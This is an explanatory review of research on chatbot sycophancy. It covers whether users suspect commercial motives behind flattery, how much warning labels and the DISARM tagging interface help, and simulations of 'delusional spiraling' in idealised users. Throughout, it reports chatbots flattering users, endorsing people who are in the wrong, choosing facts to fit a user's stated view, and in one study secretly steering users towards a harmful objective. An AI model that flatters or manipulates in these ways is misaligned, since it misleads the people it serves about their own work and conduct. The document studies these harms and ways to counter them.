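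Whether it is an error to distrust the clerk after the sale depends on what the clerk could still gain. The shop may want the customer to come back, or not to return the sunglasses, so some distrust would be reasonable, if perhaps less than before the sale. The kiosk study also had only about 34 customers for each kind of conversation, too few to rule out a modest effect of timing.

A clerk's job alone may make customers suspicious. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. A customer who already distrusts sales agents can distrust a compliment without working out its purpose. This saves effort, but it also leads the customer to dismiss honest compliments and learn nothing from them.

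Sales experience seems to make people more alert to a seller's motives. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, set up a chocolate-tasting table at a business school. The man at the table told some of the 84 participants that he worked for the chocolate company and told others that he was a student researcher. Participants who had worked in sales stayed for an average of 3.7 minutes when he claimed to be a researcher and 2.8 minutes when he claimed to work for the company. The others stayed for about 3.1 minutes in both cases. The man offered samples but no compliments, so the experiment concerns sensitivity to a seller's motives in general, not to flattery in particular. Few users have helped to sell a chatbot, so most probably lack the equivalent experience.

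### A flatterer with no visible shop

Each of these conditions looks different in a conversation with a chatbot. A shop clerk stands beside a till and may earn commission, but a chatbot appears as a text box on a plain page, so users see no seller. Vonk's point about dependence also applies, because nothing in the conversation suggests that the chatbot needs anything from the user. The company does need users to subscribe or look at advertisements, but they don't hear from it in the conversation as they would from a seller.

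The praise also seldom comes at the moment of purchase. Ruth may have paid for her subscription three weeks before the chatbot praises her shop, and her next payment may be automatic. By Campbell and Kirmani's reasoning, she should then be less likely to think of a selling motive. But with a subscription, each pleasant conversation comes before a renewal, so praise that seems as harmless as a compliment on sunglasses already paid for may still help to keep a customer. A compliment just before an invitation to upgrade should arouse more suspicion, although the company may have no greater interest in that compliment than in the earlier ones.

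Many users are absorbed in a task. Someone trying to repair a spreadsheet before a meeting has little attention left for why the chatbot called her question excellent. Unlike a customer in a shop, she can reread the conversation later. But she is usually alone, so nobody is likely to point out the flattery unless she shows them the conversation.

Users probably also want to believe praise for things they care about, such as a business plan, a poem or their conduct in a quarrel. Vonk's explanation suggests that they will be least suspicious of this praise. A user may dismiss a compliment on her choice of font but accept one on her novel, even though the same training produced both. Her dismissal of trivial flattery is therefore poor evidence that she will recognise flattery about something that matters to her.

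These differences suggest that chatbot users will suspect a commercial motive less often than shoppers do. This is an extrapolation, and it could be wrong. News about chatbots may remind users of companies' motives, and an advertisement in the conversation makes the seller visible. People may also come to treat chatbots as they treat sales staff, with a general distrust that no longer depends on timing.

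Thinking about a commercial motive doesn't always make people more sceptical. In the four studies of *Beyond Skepticism*, a paper in the Journal of Consumer Research, people could find a message more credible after drawing on their persuasion knowledge, meaning what they knew about how and why others try to persuade them. A chatbot subscriber might reason that the company wants her to renew, so it will want the chatbot's answers to be good. That reasoning would be sensible only if she could tell good advice from advice that merely pleased her.

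### Whom users credit with intentions

Users can suspect a commercial motive only if they have someone to attribute it to. In *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human!*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) compared how consumers react to offers from AI and human agents. People accepted a worse-than-expected offer more readily from an AI. The researchers attribute this to people seeing weaker intentions in the AI, which made them less inclined to think it was being selfish. People also gave the AI less credit for kindness when the offer was better than expected.

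The same reasoning about offers could apply to compliments. If Ruth believes that a chatbot wants nothing, she may regard its praise as more impartial than a friend's. She would be wrong to conclude that nobody profits from it. Garvey and colleagues also found that giving an AI human characteristics made people see stronger intentions in it. A companion app with a name and a face might therefore seem both more affectionate and more capable of scheming, though neither impression is about the company that sells the app.

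Users' informal explanations of how chatbots work vary widely. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) call these explanations "folk theories" in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They treat a user's assumptions about whose interests a system serves as part of her mental model of it. They point out that one user may take a reply as expert knowledge while another takes the same reply as scripted corporate messaging. Yet most experiments on persuasion by chatbots do not measure what intentions people attribute to the chatbot beforehand.

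Wardle and colleagues also analysed conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible. One said it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows", and another said it took anything written down as the truth. In the remarks that Wardle and colleagues quote, these participants blame the chatbot's errors on naivety, not on anyone's profit motive. Someone who thinks a chatbot is naive might discount its optimism about a candle shop without considering whether that optimism helps sell subscriptions.

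The interviewees in Shi and colleagues' study of manipulative replies likewise divided the blame among companies, the model and themselves. A user who blames the company may expect the same bias in later conversations, while one who blames the model may wait for the next version, and one who blames her own prompt may reword it.

People recognise selling in some conversations with chatbots. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a thesis on chatbots that communicate on behalf of brands, found that users recognised the intent to sell equally well whether the chatbot wrote or spoke, even though they thought the written version was more human. These conversations involved a brand, however, and it is easier to recognise that a branded assistant is meant to sell something than to work out why a general-purpose chatbot has praised an essay.

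### Compliments, agreement and sincerity

Suspicion can also depend on which signs of flattery appear together. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided. Every version had instructions to begin with the technology's benefits and drawbacks and then ask for the user's opinion. Two versions adapted to that opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one version praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other stayed neutral and professional.

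Participants then rated how artificial or insincere the replies seemed, and how much the chatbot seemed to be pretending to please them. Sun and Wang used the answers to score how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Manner | Kept presenting both sides | Adapted to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the user's opinion made a chatbot seem less authentic if it gave compliments and more authentic if its manner was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people readily accept one friendly sign, but that several together can start to look strategic. In the group that got both compliments and agreement, 26 people wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Agreement from a neutral chatbot could seem like a considered judgement. One man noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him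 and concluded that he was making good points.

The pattern is modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity scores. The contrast between the 0.48-point fall and the 0.38-point rise is statistically reliable, but judging by the paper's standard errors, neither change would be reliable on its own. Participants also rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), so the experiment may be weak evidence about how people respond to extravagant praise.

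The effect on trust is indirect. In Sun and Wang's statistical analysis, the chatbot that both complimented users and agreed with them seemed less authentic, which lowered trust, while the neutral one that agreed seemed more authentic, which raised it. But agreement also reduced reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, and compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social being. Both changes were associated with greater trust. A user can therefore doubt a chatbot's sincerity and still, on balance, be willing to rely on it.

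Quiet agreement may also do more to keep people's opinions in place. Among those who spoke to the neutral version that adapted to them, 73% kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57% for the neutral version that gave both sides. The comparison was exploratory, and opinions did not change significantly overall. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that shifts of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. If companies respond to complaints by removing the superlatives but not the agreement, users may become less suspicious of a chatbot that is no more candid.

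None of these experiments measured whether people connect a chatbot's flattery with its maker's revenue. Sun and Wang asked whether the chatbot was trying to please, which a user could believe without thinking about money, and none of the comments they quote mentions profit. Asking people whether they trust AI companies would not measure this either, because someone can distrust a company over privacy without wondering why its chatbot praised their essay. A direct test could show people a flattering reply, ask them in an open question why the chatbot had written it, and count how many mentioned the company's income unprompted.

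The table lists the conditions that seem to affect suspicion. It separates doubts about sincerity from suspicion of a selling motive, because a result for one may not hold for the other.

| Condition | Likely effect | Research | Tested on chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise comes before a purchase | Raises suspicion of a selling motive | Campbell and Kirmani | No, extrapolated from sales |
| The user is busy and the motive isn't obvious | Lowers suspicion | Campbell and Kirmani | No, extrapolated from sales |
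| Something reminds the user of persuaders' motives | Raises suspicion | Chen Xing's notes on Campbell and Kirmani | No, extrapolated from sales |
| The praise is for the user, about something she values | Lowers suspicion | Vonk, in Rogers and colleagues | No, extrapolated from flattery between people |
| The flatterer has a known sales role | Raises suspicion, sometimes without cause | Main, Dahl and Darke, in Chan | No, extrapolated from sales |
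| The user has worked in sales | Helps her distinguish strong selling motives from weak ones | Main and colleagues | No, extrapolated from sales |
| The speaker is an AI and not a person | Lowers suspicion of selfishness | Garvey, Kim and Duhachek | On AI agents that made offers, not on flattery |
| A brand's chatbot speaks instead of writing | No difference in recognising a selling intent | Ischen | Yes, on older chatbots |
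| Compliments come with agreement | Raises doubts about sincerity | Sun and Wang | Yes, but without a measure of commercial motive |
| Agreement comes in a neutral manner | Lowers doubts about sincerity | Sun and Wang | Yes, but without a measure of commercial motive |

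## Whether suspicion and warnings weaken flattery

Chatbot users may seldom think of a commercial motive on their own, but researchers can tell them that praise is empty, or that a chatbot tends to flatter, and then measure whether the flattery still works. If suspicion leads to resistance, warned users should have a more modest view of their own work or conduct, not just a lower opinion of the chatbot.

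### Praise that people know to be empty

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon Sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that commented on their contributions. The computer praised some people who believed it had assessed their work, and others who had already learned that the praise was unrelated to the quality of their work. It gave the rest neutral comments.

People who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who received neutral comments. They also thought more highly of their own performance and of the computer. Their answers were much like those of people who believed the praise.

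The praise still had an effect on people who knew it was empty, but knowing this may have weakened the effect. Fogg and Nass had about 14 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation, so they could have missed a considerable reduction. Their participants also had little else to judge by, so anyone who disregarded the praise had to form their own judgement, which may well have been favourable.

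In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta proposed an explanation for why obvious flattery is effective. Their participants read a leaflet in which a new shop complimented their sense of style, although it plainly wanted customers and could not have known how they dressed. Participants rated the shop more favourably when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think and allow for the insincerity.

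In Chan and Sengupta's dual-attitudes account, a compliment first produces a quick, pleasant reaction to the flatterer, which they call an implicit attitude. The reader then notices the motive and forms a more considered opinion, the explicit attitude, but the first reaction remains in memory alongside it. The implicit attitude had more influence than the explicit one on what participants later wanted to do. The implicit attitude was weaker in people who had first written about something they valued in themselves, which fits Vonk's argument that people accept flattery because they want to think well of themselves.

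Suppose Ruth decides that her chatbot praises everyone and that its compliment about her instinct for customers is worthless. A week later she needs quick advice about a lease. If this account is right, she may open the chatbot before she calls her accountant, because her pleasant association with it comes to mind faster than her reasons for doubting its praise.

Chan and Sengupta's results, however, concern attitudes to the flatterer. They explain why Ruth might go back to a chatbot whose flattery she has recognised, but they don't show whether she still believes in her instinct for customers. Fogg and Nass addressed that question more directly by asking people how well they had performed.

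### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of warnings on a modern chatbot in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited people who had been through an awkward dispute, such as one over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The 2,610 participants in the final sample each discussed their dispute with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

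The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It was also not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one. All participants talked to this same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation differed:

- A control group saw no banner.
- The AI label stated, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
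- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy label and added that such behaviour has "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The AI label made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. It probably told most participants nothing new.

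The other two labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The sycophancy label reduced moral trust, the belief that the chatbot is honest and well-meaning, by d = 0.18, so the average participant who saw it had about as much moral trust in the chatbot as someone at the 43rd percentile of the control group. It also reduced trust in the chatbot's competence and its perceived objectivity, each by 0.11, and people's inclination to use it again, by 0.15. The impact label had similar effects and also lowered the perceived quality of the replies, by 0.14.

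These changes are small, and some are borderline. With about 650 people in each group, an effect has to reach roughly 0.11 to be statistically reliable, and the researchers compared six perceptions for each label.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the chatbot's influence by asking participants how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair matters by apologising, making things better or changing something about themselves. Before collecting the data, they decided to conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the whole 95% interval for its effect lay below an improvement of d = 0.15, and that it had a benefit only if the whole interval lay above zero. Any other result would leave the question open.

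The table applies this rule. Positive numbers are improvements, meaning participants felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship.

| Label | Outcome | Improvement (d) | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Feeling in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the borderline |
| Sycophancy | Feeling in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Open |
| Impact | Feeling in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Open |
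| AI | Willingness to repair | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to repair | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Open |
| Impact | Willingness to repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

None of the six results establishes a benefit, but only two clearly rule out a meaningful one. When discussing their results, Ibrahim and colleagues write that none of the labels reduced susceptibility to the chatbot's advice. They are more accurate in their abstract, where they write only that warning about sycophancy "does not reliably reduce" its influence.

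Whether a benefit of 0.15 matters depends on how much harm there was to undo. Cheng and colleagues found that, in live conversations, an endorsing chatbot left people feeling 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than a critical one did, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. If we assume that answers to both questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval for the sycophancy label includes reductions of up to about a quarter in the first effect and half in the second. The best estimates are much lower, at about 12% and 18%.

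The contrast between opinion and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The sycophancy label reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08. Only the first reduction is statistically reliable, but the two are nearly the same size, and the researchers did not test whether they differ from each other. The contrast is clearer for the impact label, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 but barely changed willingness to repair.

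Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a chatbot that gave balanced advice, so they can't say whether the labels would have reduced trust in an honest chatbot just as much. If so, the labels would have made people warier of chatbots in general but no better at telling flattery from a fair assessment.

### Inoculation, reminders and timing

Ibrahim and colleagues note that their results are similar to those of *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), which found that, in political discussions, warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident.

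A label is a minimal intervention, and fuller preparation might do more. Inoculation usually means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative tactic so that they recognise it later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 participants. Participants became better at identifying manipulation, but they became better at telling true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from static media, such as posts, and may not apply to conversations.

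Ibrahim's labels described what the chatbot might do, but gave users no advice on what to do about it. The value of the accuracy reminder suggests that such advice could help. A banner with the question "What would the other person say happened?" would give users a way to check the chatbot's verdict. The question might also work without any mention of flattery, so a fair test would compare the question alone with the warning alone.

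The timing of a warning could also matter. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task than one that appeared at a quieter moment. Ibrahim's banners stayed in the same place for the whole conversation without interrupting it, and participants may have stopped looking at them. But they can't have ignored the banners entirely, because the more explicit labels changed their ratings of the chatbot.

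### Warnings that did reduce a chatbot's influence

Warnings sometimes work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a clear effect from one paragraph of text. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models were instructed to change people's minds. They argued against each participant's initial view unless it was near the middle of the scale, in which case the direction was random.

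Some participants first read a warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Orchinik and Rand estimate that these warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

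The size of the effect depends on the calculation method. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning changed their attitudes by 8.4 points on average, and warnings reduced that change by about 2.1 points, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The percentage method divides each result by the change on that topic before combining the results, so it weights topics with large and small changes differently. Both methods show a reliable reduction.

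The warnings did not reliably reduce participants' trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. This appears to be the opposite of the banner experiment, where trust fell and influence did not, but the two studies measured trust in different things. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about the technology in general, and a person can distrust one chatbot without trusting the technology less.

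Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, flagged manipulation as it happened. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM highlighted manipulative wording in the chatbot's replies, identified the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve, and kept a running summary of the conversation. People who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. They also considered the chatbot's advice more biased and the chatbot itself less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

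The researchers used 12 interviews to develop the interface, and these give some idea of why it worked. Participants paid most attention to short tags directly beneath a message. One had sensed "that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags gave them a name for it. A detailed panel beside the conversation overwhelmed people, and they rarely used it. The interface added little when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The 78% therefore applies to subtler manipulation, where users had something to learn from the tags.

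It also applies to a chatbot that really was manipulating users. Smith and colleagues did not test DISARM on an honest adviser, so they don't know whether users would have resisted good advice just as firmly if it had been tagged. An interface that monitored ordinary chatbots would sometimes raise false alarms, and a user who saw too many might ignore all its warnings.

### Why the results differ

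The chatbots in these experiments pushed people in different directions. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants faced a chatbot that argued against them, and a person can ignore such a chatbot by keeping her original opinion. Keeping that opinion doesn't undo the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, which has just endorsed it. To undo the flattery, she would have to become less sure of herself than she now feels, and a warning doesn't indicate by how much.

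This would explain why similar warnings help against an opponent but do little against a flatterer. It also fits the DISARM result, since that chatbot was steering people towards its own objective and they could resist by keeping their original position.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the warnings. Orchinik and Rand told people that a model may have motives. Ibrahim's labels described a behaviour and its effects, but not why a chatbot would behave that way or who gains from it. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers responded more to reminders of motives than of tactics. If chatbot users are similar, a warning that the company earns more when users feel good about themselves might work better than a warning that the chatbot may agree with them.

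If direction matters most, a warning about motives should still fail when the chatbot agrees with the user, but it should succeed if motives matter most. Researchers could test this by giving the same two warnings to people whose chatbot supports their view and to people whose chatbot opposes it. None of these experiments made that comparison, and they also differed in topic, model and outcome, so either explanation could be wrong.

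### Why people discount the chatbot but not its verdict

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while flattery works through feelings. They asked participants how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the chatbot had made them feel. Neither of the more explicit labels detectably reduced these feelings. Ruth might agree that her chatbot is biased and still feel that it understood her, much as Chan and Sengupta's readers liked a shop even though they hadn't taken its compliments at face value.

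Ibrahim and colleagues have a relevant measurement for only this explanation, and it is indirect. It shows that the feeling persisted despite the warning, but not that the feeling made people think they were in the right. To test that, researchers would have to make a chatbot less comforting without making it less agreeable. Earlier results give some reason to doubt that the feeling had this effect. Warm wording made no significant difference to how right Cheng's participants felt, and in Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, validation mainly affected enjoyment, while one-sided facts changed attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not measure quick, automatic reactions, so their experiment does not test the dual-attitudes account either.

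One-sided information could be a better explanation. A warning may lead a user to discount a chatbot's praise, but it does not supply what the chatbot left out. The chatbot in the banner experiment took the user's side and would not raise the idea of an apology unless asked. A user who distrusted its approval would still have to think of the apology herself. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and distinguished explicit sycophancy from subtler kinds that work through framing, omission or tone. A warning about agreement and validation mainly prepares users for the explicit kind.

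People may also accept that chatbots flatter but think that only other people fall for it. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention it as a reason a general warning may not feel personally relevant. Addressing the reader as "you", as the labels did, was apparently not enough. DISARM's tags were more personal because they pointed to a sentence the user had just received. The researchers in the banner experiment could have tested the idea simply by asking participants to compare their own susceptibility with other people's, but they did not.

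A user can accept that the warning applies to her and still believe that she earned the praise. A chatbot that agrees with people "even when you are wrong" will also agree with them when they are right, and most people who describe a quarrel think they are right. A warning may correct what Rathje and colleagues call blindness to sycophantic AI in general but not in the user's own case. For example, she may come to believe that chatbots overpraise business plans but remain sure that hers deserves the praise.

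Ibrahim and colleagues chose ambiguous disputes, so some of their participants had probably behaved reasonably, and a warning should not have changed those people's minds. Even if the warnings had made everyone resist flattery perfectly, the average effect would then have been modest. With an independent judgement of each dispute, researchers could check whether the warnings had more effect on people who were in the wrong.

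Such a standard is easiest to apply to praise for a piece of work. The abstract of *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), listed on Ye's research page, describes a method that compares praise with the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. By this measure, excessive praise was far more common in social and interpretive matters than in objective reasoning. Users also have the least to check praise against in social and interpretive matters, so that is where they can most easily go on believing they earned it, even after a warning.

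Ibrahim and colleagues also raise the possibility that a label could backfire by making users feel they understand the chatbot well enough to rely on it safely. Their results give little sign of this, since five of the six estimates lean towards a small improvement and the sixth is close to zero. But they didn't ask participants how well they thought they understood the chatbot, so they can't rule out this effect for particular users.

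### When there is little influence to remove

Sycophantic language does not always influence people's choices, and when it doesn't, a warning has no influence to reduce. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) wrote measurably sycophantic replies, yet on average people's choices became more alike after they consulted it. If it had mainly reinforced what each person was already inclined to do, their choices would have moved further apart. Accuracy also improved on questions that had a correct answer. With a more sycophantic version, choices still converged, but less. In that setting, the information in the replies affected choices more than the flattery did, so a warning that made people discount everything the chatbot said could have led them to worse decisions.

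Naveed and Fain also found little effect on a practical task. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People who worked with the accuracy-first version added more to their drafts than those who worked with the mildly sycophantic one. But there was no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, as scored by an automated grader without information about which version each person had used.

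The emails were short and had clear requirements. The chatbot also had separate instructions to give feedback on them whatever its manner, so a user could enjoy the compliments and still get useful corrections. The same researchers' policy discussions had no such requirements, and there the choice of chatbot did affect people's confidence. Those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less sure of their opinions than those who used the ordinary one. They had read no warning about flattery, but their chatbot had instructions to point out problems in their reasoning.

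## How far a fully rational, informed user is protected

Warnings have had weak or uncertain effects on people whose chatbot agrees with them. This may be because those people reasoned badly about the warning, or because an agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who weighs evidence without error.

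In "delusional spiraling", long chatbot conversations leave people confident in outlandish beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but their delusions continued to grow.

### One round of conversation

The model's user wants to settle a question with two possible answers. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether her candle shop would make money. In fact it would not, but she begins with no view either way, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

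1. Ruth states an opinion. The model draws it at random from her current belief, so if she is 70% sure the shop would make money, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π (pi), the reply is sycophantic, and the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion Ruth has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
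4. Ruth updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

In one version of the model, a sycophantic chatbot can invent a fact, and in another it can only choose between the two true ones. In both, the chatbot supports whichever opinion Ruth states rather than arguing for a particular answer.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They cite an estimate that π is 0.5 to 0.7 for real chatbots.

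### A user who trusts every reply

A naive user assumes that π is 0. She thinks a fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the shop if the shop would make money, and a 2/5 chance if it would not, so each encouraging reply multiplies her odds that it would make money by 1.5 and each discouraging one divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and gets twelve more encouraging replies than discouraging ones, her odds rise to about 130 to 1, which is above 99% confidence (99 to 1).

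With an impartial chatbot, this rarely happens, because 60% of the replies are discouraging. It happens often with an inventing chatbot when half the replies are sycophantic (π = 0.5). When Ruth says the shop would make money, 70% of replies agree, made up of the sycophantic half and two-fifths of the rest. Her confidence rises, so she states that opinion more often and gets more agreement. If she starts by doubting the shop, the same process can make her sure of the truth.

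Chandra and colleagues report that half of naive users became sure of the falsehood when π was 1, and that even a π of 0.1 significantly raised the rate. They show most of the other rates only in charts, but the model's rules are simple enough to work some of them out. The table gives the share of naive users who would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood if conversations had no limit on the number of rounds. The 100-round limit lowers these shares.

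| π | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot can only select true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Restricting the chatbot to the truth helps a good deal, but it can still choose which fact to mention. A single fact wrongly favours the shop 40% of the time, but a chatbot that can choose between two facts has at least one that does so 64% of the time.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, describes a similar problem. A user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies the kind of examples she would see if it were true. She takes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief of many such users stays exactly where it began, so the group learns nothing, even though each user tends to grow surer of the hypothesis she stated.

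Their experiment, in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, fits this account. Over three rounds with an unmodified chatbot, people's confidence in their current guess rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, although few found the rule. When the examples were random, confidence fell by 56.8 points. Participants did not know how the chatbot chose its examples, so the experiment does not show how informed users would do.

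### A user who knows about the flattery

Now suppose Ruth knows that π is 0.5 and that the chatbot may invent facts. She has just said that the shop would make money.

| Reply | Chance if the shop would make money | Chance if it would not | Effect on her odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.8 | 0.7 | Multiplies them by 1.14 |
| Disagrees | 0.2 | 0.3 | Divides them by 1.5 |

Agreement from the chatbot gives the user little information, because she would probably have got it anyway. Disagreement is as informative as it would be from an impartial chatbot, because a sycophantic reply never disagrees. One disagreement cancels about three agreements, and she would need 35 agreements in a row to reach 99% confidence.

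If the shop would lose money but she says in ten rounds that it would make money, the chatbot agrees seven times and disagrees three times on average. Together, the agreements multiply her odds in favour of the shop by about 2.5 and the disagreements divide them by about 3.4, so she moves towards the truth. A naive user given the same ten replies would multiply her odds in favour of the shop by about 5.

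The informed users in the simulations did not know π, the chatbot's level of sycophancy. They began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used the replies to infer both π and which answer was true. They spiralled catastrophically far less often than naive users. With an inventing chatbot, their rate of catastrophic spiralling was still significantly higher than with an impartial one for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards.

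### Why strong flattery is easier to detect

Ruth can tell a very sycophantic chatbot from an impartial one because it agrees with her too often. While she is undecided, she sometimes says the shop would make money and sometimes that it wouldn't, and an inventing chatbot with π at 1 agrees every time. An impartial one would agree ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. The Reddit users who retold a quarrel from the other side were deliberately making the same check, to see whether the chatbot would agree with both versions.

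Once Ruth has worked out that π is high, she gives agreement almost no weight. At a π of 0.9, an agreeing reply multiplies her odds by only 1.02. At 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.39, nearly as much as a reply from an impartial chatbot, and the pattern is much harder to spot. Her check also becomes less useful as she grows more confident. At 95% confidence, she states the opposite opinion only once in 20 rounds, and steady agreement could mean she is right.

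A user who asks a chatbot whether to open a shop can detect its flattery and still not know whether she should. When π is high, meaning the chatbot flatters often, the simulated informed users have no reliable source of information, so they tend to stay near 50% confidence. This keeps them from becoming falsely certain, but they learn little.

A chatbot limited to true facts is harder to detect because it can't always find one that agrees with the user. Even with π at 1, it agrees in 64% of the rounds where Ruth is wrong and 84% of those where she is right. A chatbot that can invent facts has similar rates, 70% and 80%, with π at only 0.5. Chandra and colleagues found that, for informed users, the factual chatbot caused more spirals than the inventing one, and significantly more than an impartial chatbot when π was 0.2 or higher.

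They suggest that selecting true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. The facts also remain informative. If Ruth knows that the factual chatbot always flatters, its agreement still multiplies her odds by 1.31, while agreement from an inventing chatbot that always flatters gives her no information. Her beliefs can therefore move further in both directions, and the more they move, the more often she will by chance become 99% confident of something false.

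### How much risk remains

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the informed user "remains vulnerable". Their simulations show reliable increases, but the size of these increases is easy to misjudge because the charts have different scales. The vertical axis runs to 60% for naive users and to only 1.5% for informed ones.

The rates are so low because the informed user has the right starting odds and a correct model of how the chatbot behaves, so when she is 99% sure of something, she is right at least 99 times in 100. Imagine 19,800 such users, half with a shop that would make money and half with one that would not. Even if all 9,900 users with a good shop become 99% sure that it is good, there can be at most one mistaken user for every 99 correct ones. So at most 100 of the 9,900 users with a bad shop, or 1 in 99, can be equally sure that theirs is good.

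This ceiling of about 1% holds however long the conversation lasts and however the chatbot selects or invents its facts. It limits the average rate across all the values of π that the user considered possible, so the rate at one value can be somewhat above 1% if it is lower at others. If she knows π exactly, the ceiling applies to that value. If the chatbot invents facts and π is 0.5, knowing this would cut her chance of eventually becoming sure of the falsehood from about 31% to at most 1%.

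Even an impartial chatbot misleads 0.8% of the users who rightly trust it, because a series of true facts can by chance suggest a false conclusion. Most of the 1% therefore comes from the risk of learning from imperfect evidence, which exists with or without flattery.

Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." But by the same arithmetic, the model's impartial chatbot would delude several million out of a billion users, so the model's rates can't be used to estimate how many people will be harmed. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result. The study relies on simulation, and the simulated users who go wrong in large numbers calculate perfectly but are mistaken about the chatbot.

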